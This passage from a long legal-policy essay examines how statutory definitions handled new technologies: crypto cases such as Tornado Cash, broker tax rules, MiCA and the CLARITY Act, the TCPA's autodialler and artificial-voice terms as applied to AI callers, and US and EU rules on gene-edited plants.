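The 1977 Act does not define "property", so the court looked for the word's ordinary meaning at the time. The property law blog inversecondemnation quotes the court's conclusion that property is "capable of being owned" and that ownership requires at least some dominion over a thing. Nobody could change the contracts, remove them or exclude anyone from using them. OFAC's regulations defined property to include contracts and services, but according to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court thought this definition also required something a person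 could own. The court reasoned that an immutable program has no party behind it to make an agreement, and that the code is a tool people use, rather than a service somebody performs. The court gave OFAC's interpretation no special weight, but said it would have reached the same result under any standard.

The court also doubted whether the sanctions worked, observing in a passage White reproduces that the North Koreans "are not actually blocked from retrieving their assets". That is true, but it understates what the sanctions could do. As Willett himself explains, a pool hides its users better as more people deposit coins. Even though nobody could shut the pools down, scaring away law-abiding Americans would therefore have made them less useful to the hackers.

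The ruling on the word "property" still seems right. The coins inside a pool are property and belong to the depositors, so OFAC can legally block a hacker's coins, but it has no bank to carry out the order. OFAC tried to make up for this by blocking the code itself, which the statute's wording did not cover. Willett called the agency's concerns "undeniably legitimate" and suggested that Congress might update the Act.

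The decision covers only contracts that nobody can change. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* notes that contracts with an upgrade mechanism may still fall within OFAC's authority. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025. The following month, the trial court set the designation aside and barred the department from enforcing it.

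### "Broker": a definition Congress wrote for crypto and a rule it repealed

The other three terms, or at least the wording they rest on, are older than bitcoin, but Congress wrote new language for tax reporting with crypto in mind. A broker has to tell the tax authorities what its customers received for the assets they sold. The tax code had long defined "broker" to include paid middlemen, and the infrastructure law of November 2021 added anyone who, for payment, is "responsible for regularly providing any service effectuating transfers of digital assets" for another person.

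Read literally, those words could cover people who write wallet software or run the computers that maintain a blockchain, who usually don't know whose transactions they are helping to complete. In mid-2024 the Treasury issued a rule for companies that hold customers' assets. In December 2024 it issued a separate rule for DeFi, which it divided into three layers: the interface where a user places an order, the smart contracts that carry out the trade, and the blockchain that records it. Only businesses at the interface layer would have counted as brokers. They would have had to collect users' names and tax numbers and report those users' sales from 2027.

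The rule had a good practical basis, because a company often runs the website even when nobody runs the program behind it. Supporters could also point out that a gain is taxable wherever the sale takes place, so exempting DeFi gives it an advantage over ordinary exchanges. Opponents argued that the Treasury had interpreted "effectuating transfers" too broadly, since a website that passes on an instruction never holds the assets or completes the trade. They also objected that the company running the website would have to collect sensitive personal data that it had no other reason to keep.

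Congress repealed the DeFi rule before it took effect, and President Trump signed the repeal on 10 April 2025. The law that Congress used bars the Treasury from issuing a substantially similar rule without new legislation. The 2021 definition is still in the tax code, and companies that hold customers' crypto must still report. The DeFi gap is thus deliberate deregulation, unlike the gap in *Van Loon*, which came from a word Congress chose in 1977.

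### The EU's exclusion for full decentralisation

The European Union wrote a new law for the whole field, the 2023 Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which has applied in full since 30 December 2024. It defines a crypto-asset by its technology, as a digital representation of value or of a right that people can transfer and store using a distributed ledger "or similar technology". It places duties on issuers and on service providers such as exchanges.

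MiCA's drafters knew that some crypto-assets would have no issuer and some services no intermediary. The preamble says that services provided "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary" should fall outside the regulation, but that it does apply when only part of a service is decentralised. The rules for issuers do not apply to an asset with no identifiable issuer, such as bitcoin, but an exchange that trades it must still comply with MiCA.

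However, MiCA never defines "fully decentralised". A program that nobody can alter may still have a company-run website, a group of voting token holders and developers who collect fees, and the preamble does not specify how many of these it can have and still count as fully decentralised. National regulators therefore have to decide case by case. The economic stakes are modest for now. The EU's banking and securities authorities estimated in January 2025 that DeFi held about 4% of the value of the world's crypto-assets.

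### Whether the old definitions failed

One view is that the American definitions still worked well and the problem was enforcement. The SEC could apply *Howey* to a token sale just as it had to an orange grove, and FinCEN brought exchanges under its rules four years after bitcoin appeared. Gary Gensler, SEC chair under President Biden, argued that most tokens were securities and that the industry was failing to comply. Some of his critics also blamed enforcement, but they complained that the agency sued companies instead of writing rules they could follow. The SEC's 2026 interpretation describes this complaint as one of "regulation by enforcement".

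The other view is that the definitions never fitted. Securities disclosures are mostly about a company's managers, finances and plans, and a network without managers has nobody to write them. Ryan VanGrack, the vice chair of Coinbase, told NPR that tens of millions of Americans invest in products without clear regulatory oversight (*A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate*, 2026). Coinbase stood to gain from the bill he was promoting, but the SEC also concedes that *Howey* is hard to apply, partly because people have varying degrees of control over crypto systems.

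The first view is stronger for start-ups that sell tokens and companies that hold customers' coins, because these businesses make promises or control funds as their predecessors did. The second is stronger for programs like the Tornado Cash pools, and resales fall somewhere between. Neither view accounts for changes in policy while the wording stays the same. NPR reports that the SEC's approach to crypto changed radically when the presidency changed hands. When the same statute can support such different policies, businesses and investors cannot rely on it for long, even if one of the readings is correct.

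### The American bill in late 2026

The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act would replace some of this uncertainty with new definitions. The House of Representatives passed a version on 17 July 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* (2026). Cahill's *Slowly, Then All at Once* (2026) reports that the Senate Banking Committee approved its text by 15 votes to 9 in May 2026, and the official record in govinfo's *Digital Asset Market Clarity (CLARITY) Act* shows that the committee filed its report on 1 June. On 22 July, *Lummis Releases Updated Clarity Act Text* (2026), from the office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, announced a text that merged the work of two committees.

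The bill would divide oversight between the SEC and the CFTC, giving the CFTC the larger share. It keeps the idea behind *Howey*'s third element by defining a token as an "ancillary asset" if its value depends on the entrepreneurial or managerial efforts of its originator, the person who launched it. The Senate Banking and Agriculture Committees' *Section-by-Section Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026) explains that the bill treats the token itself as a commodity but requires disclosures at the start and twice a year. The disclosures stop once the originator or an intermediary certifies that those efforts have ended. The bill presumes that a token is an ancillary asset unless the originator or an intermediary supplies evidence to the contrary, so Ben would not have to work out its status from old promises.

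For trading programs, the July text in U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* defines decentralisation mainly by the absence of control. A DeFi trading protocol counts as "non-decentralized" if any of these is true:

- a person, or a group acting together, has the authority to control it or materially alter how it works;
- it does not run solely on transparent rules fixed in advance in its source code;
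- a person, or a group acting together, can restrict, censor or prohibit its use.

The people in control would then have to follow the securities and money-laundering rules that apply to the functions they perform, regardless of the technology they use. The software itself would not have to register, which avoids the difficulty in FinCEN's 2019 guidance. A revised text in September added that those who control such protocols would register with the CFTC, according to The Block's *Senate Republicans unveil revised crypto bill ahead of key Clarity Act vote* (2026).

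This is more precise than MiCA's preamble, but it could prove too generous to large token holders. Under the July text, a "decentralized governance system", such as a transparent system of voting by token holders, does not count as a person or group in control merely because it operates. Participants count as a group if they are under common control or have agreed to exercise control jointly. A few large holders who vote the same way without an agreement would seem not to count as a group, even if together they can change the program at will. The bill also lets a security council take limited emergency measures against a cyberattack without counting as a controller, provided that no person can act alone.

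The National Sheriffs' Association's *NSA Letter to Senate on CLARITY Act* (2026) objects to exempting decentralised services that criminals will predictably use from money-laundering rules. The bill's supporters can fairly answer that a developer who cannot stop a payment cannot screen it either. But developers decide how much control to keep before they release a program, and a rule that applied at that stage could still influence them. The bill would still require exchanges and brokers to manage the risks of sending customers' trades through DeFi. The Treasury would also issue guidance for American-run websites that connect users to DeFi programs, similar to the websites covered by the repealed tax rule.

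Opponents had other reasons to resist the bill. The Block reports a dispute over President Trump's crypto wealth and how far the bill should restrict officials' dealings in digital assets. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shadow SEC Statement No. 14* (2026) criticised the bill's long list of exemptions from SEC regulation. On 15 September the Senate voted 49 to 50 on a motion to begin considering the bill, and the motion needed 60 votes to pass, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). The bill's sponsors were still seeking support in mid-November, according to Daodu's *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026). If the bill does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

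## Automatic diallers and artificial voices: two definitions in one statute

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) requires callers to get a person's consent before making certain automated calls. These are calls that use either an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialler, or "an artificial or prerecorded voice". The Act defines an autodialler by how the machine handles telephone numbers, but it does not define an artificial or prerecorded voice. The crypto cases involved terms from several unrelated laws, which makes it hard to tell how much the wording mattered. The two TCPA terms are easier to compare because Congress wrote them at the same time to address the same nuisance. The autodialler definition no longer covers most modern calling systems, while the voice wording has so far extended to AI-generated speech without amendment.

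### A machine that made up numbers

The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* (2011) defines an autodialler as equipment with the capacity to "store or produce telephone numbers to be called ..." and to dial them. A sequential generator might start at 555-0100 and go on to 555-0101 and 555-0102, while a random one made up the digits, so a telemarketer with such a machine did not need a list of customers.

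An autodialler called the numbers it generated regardless of whose they were. The Supreme Court's *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021) says Congress was worried that these machines could ring emergency lines at random and tie up every line of an organisation whose numbers ran in sequence. In 1991, the use of a number generator was also a fair sign of an unwanted sales call. Midland Credit Management (2020), a debt-collection company with an interest in a narrow definition, argued in a brief to the Court that telemarketers were distinctive in relying on random and sequential dialling.

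The ban covers any call to a mobile phone made with an autodialler, whether or not it is telemarketing, unless there is an emergency or the recipient has consented. Recipients can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

### Customer lists and the smartphone problem

Computer databases then let companies call lists of customers, debtors or people who had filled in an online form. This wasted fewer calls on dead lines than dialling made-up numbers, but changed little for the people who answered the phone. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, observed that lists had become much more cost-effective. It decided that predictive diallers, which ring numbers from a list and pass anyone who answers to a free agent, were autodiallers too.

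It was difficult to cover these systems without covering everything else that dials. In 2015 the FCC ruled that a device's "capacity" included functions it could gain through added software, and a smartphone can gain almost any function that way. In *ACA International v. FCC* (2018), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. set this interpretation aside as unreasonably broad. The court gave the example of a woman who sends a group text inviting ten people to a party without first getting their consent. Under the FCC's interpretation, she would have broken federal law ten times and would owe at least $5,000. The court also found that the FCC had contradicted itself on whether an autodialler must generate numbers or may call from a list, though it thought the agency might be able to adopt either reading.

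Other appeals courts then disagreed over how to read the definition. In *Gadelhak v. AT&T Services Inc* (2020), the appeals court in Chicago held that a tool which picked numbers from a customer database and texted them was not an autodialler. The appeals court in New York, in an opinion published by FindLaw, said the statutory language "leaves much to interpretation" and chose the broader reading. Congress had meanwhile passed the TRACED Act, which let the FCC penalise first-time offenders and gave it four years to pursue intentional ones. But the Act did not settle whom the penalties applied to because, as the Congressional Research Service's *What Is An Autodialer?* (2020) pointed out, it left open a central question, what exactly a robocall is.

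### A comma in *Facebook v. Duguid*

Noah Duguid kept getting texts from Facebook warning him that someone had logged in to his account, though he had never had one. Facebook sent the warnings automatically to numbers that its users had supplied. Duguid could not make them stop, so he sued on behalf of everyone in his position. Romoser (2021) notes in *Court says Facebook did not violate anti-spam law* that Facebook was texting numbers already in its database, so the company argued that it had not used a random or sequential number generator.

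The case depended on whether the phrase about the generator modifies only "produce" or "store" as well. On the first reading, a machine that stores numbers and dials them, as Facebook's system did, is an autodialler. On the second, a machine without a generator is not an autodialler. Ordinary English supports both patterns. If members may "borrow or return books, using a library card", they need the card for both, but people who "grow or buy vegetables, using a credit card" use the card only for buying.

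In April 2021 all nine justices sided with Facebook, although Justice Alito did not accept all of the reasoning. The Court held that a phrase at the end of a short list normally applies to the whole list, and that the comma before the phrase in this statute supported that reading. Duguid relied on a rival rule that a modifier applies only to the words immediately before it. The Court replied that those words were "telephone numbers to be called", so the rule did not help him.

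The Court also reasoned that, on Duguid's reading, virtually every modern mobile phone would be an autodialler, because it can store and dial numbers. Duguid warned that the narrow reading would tie the law to a "senescent technology", one likely to become outdated quickly. The Court answered that this might be true, but it could not rewrite the Act to modernise it. Shanor, in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*, describes the number generator as already obsolescent.

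Congress seems to have been worried about more than jammed switchboards and emergency lines, because it also recorded that people found automated or prerecorded calls a nuisance "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message". If those had been its only concerns, the definition would still serve its purpose and one could deny that it had lapsed. The Court's worry about smartphones was serious, though. The Act defined the device by what it is able to do and banned every kind of call made with it, so a broad reading of the definition would have covered ordinary people's calls to their friends.

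### After the decision

ACA International, the debt collectors' trade body that had brought the 2018 case, called *Duguid* "a huge victory for callers" because it excluded dialling from stored lists. It also warned its members that the Act still applied. A company that plays a recording to people on its list still needs their consent under the Act's rule on artificial or prerecorded voices. The decision mainly freed bulk texting and calls that software dials but a live employee conducts.

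Plaintiffs looked for a way round the ruling, for example by targeting systems that use a random number generator to decide the order in which they call the people on a list. EPIC (2022), a privacy group, argued in a brief that *Duguid* had not required an autodialler to generate telephone numbers, and that such a requirement would make the Act's exception for consent pointless. The point about consent is a good one about the text, since someone who dials made-up numbers can hardly have asked the recipients beforehand. As policy, however, EPIC's reading would have made liability depend on how a computer shuffles a list, which makes no difference to the people on it. The appeals court for the western states rejected the argument later that year.

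Lawsuits over diallers seem to have become less common. Troutman, a lawyer who defends companies in these cases, remarks in *NICE WIN!* (2026) on not having seen a good ruling on the definition "in a while". The ruling it reports found that a click-to-dial system was not an autodialler, and the plaintiff had no lawyer. It is harder to say whether people now receive more calls. The FCC stated in 2024 that robocalls and robotexts were consistently its largest category of consumer complaint, but many of those calls and texts come from fraudsters who would ignore any definition.

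Some states wrote broader laws. From July 2021, Florida required written consent for sales calls made with an automated system "for the selection or dialing" of numbers, and Oklahoma adopted similar wording the next year. These laws avoided the smartphone problem because they covered only sales calls. Florida's law led to many class actions, and in 2023 the legislature changed "or" to "and", so that the law covered only systems that both selected and dialed numbers.

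The federal definition also remains formally in place. According to Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls* (2026), the FCC's new opt-out rules, due to take effect on 25 November 2026, still refer to calls made with an automatic telephone dialing system.

### "Artificial or prerecorded voice"

In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice suggested that they skip the state's primary and save their votes for November. The FCC had opened an inquiry into AI calls in November 2023. On 8 February it issued a ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), which confirmed that the statute's restrictions on artificial voices cover current AI technologies that generate human voices. The commissioners were unanimous, and none of the companies,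 state attorneys general and others who had sent comments opposed the conclusion.

The FCC's main reason for treating an AI voice as artificial is that "a person is not speaking" the message. That reasoning would have made sense in 1991, when synthetic voices sounded robotic, and it does not depend on how a machine produces the sound. The autodialler definition names a component, so it stopped covering machines that did the same job without it. The voice wording instead describes what the listener hears. It also covers both artificial and prerecorded voices, so a voice that no one recorded in advance can still be artificial.

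The FCC could also draw on earlier decisions. In a 2023 opinion, an appeals court had described artificial voices as including those "originated by artificial intelligence". In 2020 the FCC had considered soundboards, which let a live agent play recorded clips in response to what the customer says, and held that the agent's presence did not exempt the call from the Act.

The statute's use of "artificial voice" can cover too many calls. It includes a call from a man who cannot speak and uses a speech synthesiser to ring a friend's mobile phone, and the FCC has proposed an exemption for such calls. The FCC's explanation does not settle whether the term also covers software that changes a live agent's accent during a call, which is harder to classify because a person is speaking but the sound the customer hears is partly synthetic.

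The exemption is part of the FCC's proposed rule of the same title (2024), which would also define an "AI-generated call". The proposed definition mentions machine learning, predictive algorithms and large language models, and its phrase "computational technology" would cover practically any speech synthesiser. The FCC asked whether it needed the definition, given that the statute already covers artificial voices. It probably does not need one to decide which calls require consent, and a list of current techniques is likely to become outdated sooner than the 1991 wording. A separate definition would be more useful for the FCC's other proposal, that callers should tell people when a voice is AI-generated.

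### AI agents that hold a conversation

Unlike a recording, which plays the same message to everyone, a conversational AI agent listens and replies. The National Consumer Law Center's *Top Six TCPA/Robocall Developments* identifies such agents as the case where people were unsure whether the Act applied. The FCC addressed this by ruling that there is no exception for technology claimed to be equivalent to a live agent.

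The FCC's AI voice ruling now carries less weight because the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp.* (2025) that trial courts must interpret the TCPA for themselves, with "appropriate respect" for the agency's view. The case concerned another term in the Act, "telephone facsimile machine". A chiropractic practice had sued over unwanted fax advertisements, partly on behalf of people who received them through online fax services. The FCC ruled in 2019 that an online service is not a fax machine. The trial court considered itself bound by that ruling, so the practice could claim only for the 12 faxes that had reached its own machine, a total of $6,000. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, as part of a broader reduction in judicial deference to agencies. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke lists the AI voice ruling among the FCC interpretations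 that defendants can now challenge.

It would probably be hard to win an argument that AI voice agents fall outside the Act's rules on "artificial or prerecorded" voices. TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) accepts that an agent that composes its replies during the call is arguably not "prerecorded", but considers it close to impossible to argue that something called artificial intelligence isn't artificial. The conclusion is more convincing than the argument, because the Act covers artificial voices, and the software's name doesn't show that its voice is artificial. The FCC's test, whether a person is speaking, is a better reason for the same conclusion.

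A defendant could argue that the law's purpose doesn't extend to AI agents, because robocalls were maddening partly because nobody was listening, and an AI agent can answer a question or agree not to call again. But requiring a live voice also limited the number of calls, since a company had to pay someone to make each one, and an AI agent removes that limit. No court appears to have ruled directly on a conversational agent yet, but one may have to soon. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* reports a proposed class action in Texas against law firms accused of using AI-generated calls to find clients.

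At least one group has asked for permission to use AI voices instead of disputing the definition. In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative organisation, petitioned the FCC to let political groups call mobile phones with artificial voices, including AI-generated ones, without consent. Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, reports the group's argument that the current rules are outdated and restrict free speech. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, warned on behalf of the National Consumer Law Center that approval could spread deepfakes of recognisable voices. According to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026), an FCC spokesperson had told Reuters by late October that there were "zero plans" to act on the request.

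### Calls that change speakers, and texts

The voice trigger has a weakness however "artificial" is defined, because the Act forbids making or initiating a call with an artificial or recorded voice. In January 2026 the appeals court for the western states decided *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, a case about a text message with a video attached. Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026) explains that the claim failed because the recipient had to choose to play the video. Backman and Taub (2026), in *You Had Me at Hello*, read the decision more broadly, as limiting the trigger to calls that begin with an artificial or recorded voice. An Illinois trial court had already reached a similar result for a recording played during a live operator's call, according to JD Supra's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call*.

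On that reading, an employee could say hello and then hand the call to an AI agent. This may match what annoyed people in 1991, which was picking up the phone and hearing a machine. But it fits voice cloning badly, because a cloned voice can deceive someone as well in the second minute of a call as in the first.

The gap is larger for text messages. A language model can hold a persuasive conversation by text with everyone on a company's list. After *Duguid*, a system that texts from a stored list is not an autodialler. JD Supra reports that in *Risher v. Adecco* (2022), a California federal court held that a chatbot's text messages are not an artificial or prerecorded voice.

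| Contact with a mobile phone, without consent | Autodialler? | Artificial or prerecorded voice? |
|---|---|---|
| A machine dials random numbers and plays a tape | Yes | Yes |
| Software dials from a customer list and an employee talks | No | No |
| An AI agent calls people on a customer list | No | Yes, according to the FCC |
| An employee starts the call and an AI agent takes over | No | Doubtful after *Howard* |
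| A chatbot texts people on a customer list | No | No, according to *Risher* |

People who receive such texts may still be able to sue under a separate part of the Act, which covers unwanted sales calls to people on the national do-not-call registry. Since *McLaughlin*, courts have disagreed about whether a text is a "telephone call". A Texas federal court held in January 2026 that it is, relying on a broad definition of "call" from 1990, according to JD Supra. A Georgia court held the opposite the following month in a case against 1-800-Flowers, described in Hogan Lovells' *District courts increasingly divided on whether the TCPA allows Do-Not-Call claims*. WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026) reports that the appeals court in Chicago has since agreed with the Georgia court. In the states that the appeals court covers, someone on the registry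 who gets a chatbot's sales texts can no longer sue under that part of the Act.

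## Gene-edited plants: one technique under European and American definitions

A US Department of Agriculture rule from 1987 covers genetically engineered organisms mainly if making them involved a plant pest. Gene editing doesn't need one, so the rule, like the autodialler definition, depends on something that newer technology can do without. European law covers almost any artificial alteration of an organism's genes, with an exemption for some older methods. The same edited plant can therefore fall outside the American rule but need full authorisation in Europe.

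### From inserted genes to small edits

Early genetic engineers mostly gave a crop a gene from another species, a method called transgenesis. They often used *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants by inserting some of its DNA into their cells. Engineers replaced the tumour genes with the gene they wanted. Many also added a piece of DNA from a plant virus to switch the new gene on. The finished crop usually contained DNA from organisms that harm plants, though not in a form that could cause disease.

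In CRISPR editing, a guide molecule leads an enzyme to a chosen place in the plant's DNA, the enzyme cuts it, and the cell repairs the cut. The repair often drops or adds a few nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, which can be enough to disable a gene. A breeder can then select offspring that have the edit but not the editing tools. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, date the description of CRISPR to 2012 and say the new techniques are more precise, faster and more accessible.

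An edit of this kind resembles a mutation. For decades, breeders have deliberately caused mutations by treating seeds with radiation or chemicals, which change the DNA in many random places, and then looking for useful plants among the seedlings. Gene editing and this older method are both forms of mutagenesis, and the European dispute was largely about that word.

### The American plant-pest trigger

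The United States had no statute on genetic engineering in 1987, so the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, based its rule on two older laws against plant pests. The rule, 7 CFR part 340, requires a developer to notify APHIS or get a permit before importing a "regulated article", moving it between states or planting it outdoors. The developer can later petition APHIS to deregulate the organism.

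According to the text in APHIS's *Movement of Certain Genetically Engineered Organisms* (2025), an engineered organism is a regulated article in any of these cases:

- the organism that supplied the new DNA, the one that received it, or the vector that carried it belongs to a listed group and is a plant pest;
- its classification is unknown;
- APHIS determines that it is a plant pest, or has reason to believe so.

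A plant pest is, roughly, an insect, bacterium, fungus, virus or similar organism that can injure plants or cause disease in them. The list includes *Agrobacterium* and all plant viruses, so the rule covered most engineered crops of the time. This was convenient for APHIS, but the use of a pest in engineering a crop was a poor sign of danger, since a maize plant does not become a pest because a disarmed bacterium delivered one of its genes.

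The trigger had begun to fail before CRISPR. In 2011 APHIS told the lawn-care company Scotts that the rule did not cover its Kentucky bluegrass, which Scotts had engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. The bluegrass was transgenic, but Scotts had made it without using a plant pest. The company had taken DNA from other plants and inserted it with a gene gun, a device that shoots DNA-coated particles into cells.

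### The mushroom that resisted browning

In 2015 Yinong Yang, a plant pathologist at Pennsylvania State University, asked APHIS whether an edited white button mushroom was regulated under the 1987 test. Yang had used CRISPR to delete a few nucleotides from one of the genes for polyphenol oxidase, an enzyme that helps turn mushrooms brown. The deletion slowed the browning.

1. *Genetic engineering.* The rule defines this as modification by recombinant DNA techniques, which combine DNA from different sources in a laboratory. Editing often uses such DNA to deliver the CRISPR tools, so assume that this part is met.
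2. *Donor.* There was none, because the edit removed DNA and added nothing.
3. *Recipient.* Many fungi are on the list, but a listed organism counts only if it can injure plants. Button mushrooms live on compost.
4. *Vector.* APHIS concluded from Yang's information that the mushroom contained no introduced genetic material, so nothing from a pest remained in it.
5. *Unknown or suspected pests.* The species is familiar, and APHIS had no reason to think that slower browning would make it attack plants.

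APHIS replied in April 2016 that part 340 did not cover the mushroom, but that other agencies' rules might still apply, including those of the FDA, which oversees most food safety. Yang had used a voluntary procedure called "Am I Regulated". Developers who were confident of the answer did not have to ask, so APHIS would not necessarily learn about every edited organism outside its rule.

Critics call the result an accidental gap, since nobody in 1987 decided to exempt edited organisms. Defenders reply that the rule exists to protect plants from pests, and a mushroom that stays white longer threatens no plant. They are right about the mushroom, though the rule produced a sensible result there more or less by luck. Their argument is weaker for the bluegrass, which the rule let through on the same grounds as the mushroom, even though a grass that survives a common weedkiller could become a troublesome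 weed.

### The 2020 rule and its vacatur

APHIS amended part 340 six times between 1988 and 2005, mostly to add exemptions and simpler procedures. But replacing the criterion that triggers regulation took nearly 15 years of proposals before the final rule of May 2020, according to Daily Intake's *Federal Court Vacates APHIS GMO Movement Rule* (2025).

The 2020 rule covered engineered plants generally, whether or not a pest had supplied DNA, so it was broader than the old rule for a plant like the bluegrass. But it explicitly exempted plants with a single change that conventional breeding could achieve, such as a deletion or the substitution of one nucleotide pair. For other plants, a developer could ask APHIS to review whether the combination of crop, trait and mechanism plausibly posed a greater pest risk.

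The National Family Farm Coalition and two other groups sued in July 2021. On 2 December 2024, Judge James Donato of the federal trial court in northern California vacated (cancelled) the rule. Informa Markets' *New court ruling overturns USDA rule on genetic engineering in plants* quotes his two main reasons. The first was that APHIS had thought for over a decade that part 340 should also use the agency's separate power over noxious weeds, then left this out without mentioning the concerns it had raised itself. The second was that APHIS had ignored evidence against the scientific premise of the exemption for conventional breeding. Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms* reports that the judge did not make his order retroactive, partly because APHIS had already exempted at least 99 plants.

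The ruling restored the old text, which does not use the noxious-weed power either. The groups that sued wanted stricter oversight, but the restored rule lets a developer who avoids plant pests avoid regulation altogether. The judge was reviewing the reasons APHIS gave for its new rule and did not endorse the old one. Another new rule would have to address both weeds and the evidence on breeding.

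No replacement is yet in force, and the plant-pest trigger that APHIS wrote almost forty years ago is again the working definition. APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations* shows that the agency restarted the "Am I Regulated" procedure in January 2025 and petitions in March, then restored the earlier wording to the official code in June. *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that APHIS announced a new petition on 9 November 2026.

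### The European exemption for mutagenesis

Directive 2001/18, the EU law on releasing genetically modified organisms (GMOs), defines a GMO by how its genetic material was changed. The definition covers any organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material has been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally" by mating or natural recombination. To sell a GMO, a company needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment and must label and trace the product.

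On its own, this definition would cover crops bred using radiation. The directive therefore exempts mutagenesis that does not involve recombinant nucleic acid molecules, but it does not specify which kinds of mutagenesis. CRISPR can also produce mutations, and developers can deliver its tools without recombinant DNA, so the exemption, like the one for model aircraft, could have come to cover much that its drafters had not considered.

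A French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, and eight other groups brought the question to court, mainly out of concern about herbicide-tolerant crops. The EU's Court of Justice decided the case, C-528/16, in July 2018. Its adviser, Advocate General Michal Bobek, had proposed that the exemption should cover new methods as well as old ones if they met the condition about recombinant molecules. The Court disagreed, reasoning in four steps:

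- Mutagenesis alters genes in a way that does not occur naturally, so the resulting plants are GMOs unless the exemption applies.
- The wording of the exemption does not settle which methods it covers. The directive's preamble, however, says the law should not apply to techniques that have conventionally been used in a number of applications and have a long safety record.
- The risks of the new methods might prove similar to those of transgenesis. Direct changes to a plant's DNA can have the same effects as a foreign gene, and the new methods produce altered varieties much faster and in greater numbers than random mutation.
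- Exempting them would therefore undermine the directive's aim of preventing harm before it happens.

According to the EU's later summary in *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the directive still covered methods that had appeared or mostly developed since its adoption in 2001. The Court had in effect excluded those methods from the exemption.

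### Whether Europe caught too much

Critics of the ruling object that wheat grown from irradiated seed is exempt, though it may have a great many unmapped mutations, while wheat edited to have one small deletion at a known place needs an authorisation. A 2021 European Commission study similarly concluded that the GMO laws were not fit for regulating plants from certain new techniques and that their requirements could be disproportionate.

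Defenders reply that the number of changes is the wrong measure. Testbiotech's *Regulation of NGT plants* (2025) argues that CRISPR can overcome many of the natural mechanisms that keep important plant genes from changing too much too quickly. Editing also lets breeders choose mutations instead of accepting those that arise by chance.

This is a fair reason for caution about ambitious edits, but it does little to justify treating a single small deletion like a transgenic crop. The Court's reliance on experience was reasonable in 2018, when few people had grown edited crops. That argument should weaken as people elsewhere gain experience with them, and the Court did not say how much safe use would be enough.

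The directive's definition, based on the production method, is also harder to enforce for gene editing, which may leave no evidence in the product. Laboratories can generally detect a transgene, but a network of European GMO laboratories confirmed in 2023 that no test can distinguish an edited plant from one that arose naturally if both have the same DNA sequence. An inspector checking imported grain from such a plant would have to rely on the seller's paperwork.

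### Two categories and a numerical test

On 17 June 2026, the EU adopted a regulation on plants made with "new genomic techniques", or NGT plants. It covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis, which includes most CRISPR editing, or by cisgenesis, which inserts DNA that breeders could have brought in by crossing related plants. Plants with genes from species too distantly related to cross stay under the older law.

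Category 1 is for NGT plants that could also have occurred naturally or come from conventional breeding. Once an authority has verified that a plant qualifies, the GMO rules no longer apply to it. The check involves no risk assessment. Seed must carry the label "NGT-1", and organic farmers may not use such seed. All other NGT plants are in category 2 and still need authorisation, though their developers must supply somewhat different evidence.

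To qualify for category 1 by targeted mutagenesis, a plant may have insertions or substitutions of up to 20 nucleotides each, and deletions of any length. It may have no more than three such changes in any one protein-coding sequence, and no more than 20 per monoploid genome (a single set of the plant's chromosomes). A plant with two sets can therefore have up to 40 changes, and bread wheat, which has six, up to 120.

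| Edit, if the plant meets the other conditions | Category |
|---|---|
| Deletion of 5,000 nucleotides | 1 |
| Insertion of 20 nucleotides | 1 |
| Insertion of 21 nucleotides that do not occur in the breeding pool | 2 |
| Four substitutions within one protein-coding sequence | 2 |
| One substitution intended to make the plant tolerate a herbicide | 2 |

The last row comes from a separate exclusion. A plant cannot be in category 1 if its developer intends the changes to make it tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticidal substance. According to the regulation's preamble, herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique". Yet a herbicide-tolerant plant bred with radiation remains exempt, so a plant's legal treatment still depends on how it was bred.

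The numbers only roughly approximate what nature or a breeder could produce. Robinson and Antoniou (2026), in *Submission of Claire Robinson, Co-Director, GMWatch and Michael Antoniou*, argue that these criteria are inadequate by themselves. They have a point about combinations, since each of 40 changes may be of an ordinary kind, yet a breeder would be extraordinarily lucky to find a chosen set of 40 in one plant. The size of a change is also a weak guide to its effect, because one substitution can alter an important protein while a long deletion may have no noticeable effect. But a test requiring developers to show that breeding would have produced each plant would be nearly impossible to administer. The Commission can revise the criteria as scientific knowledge advances.

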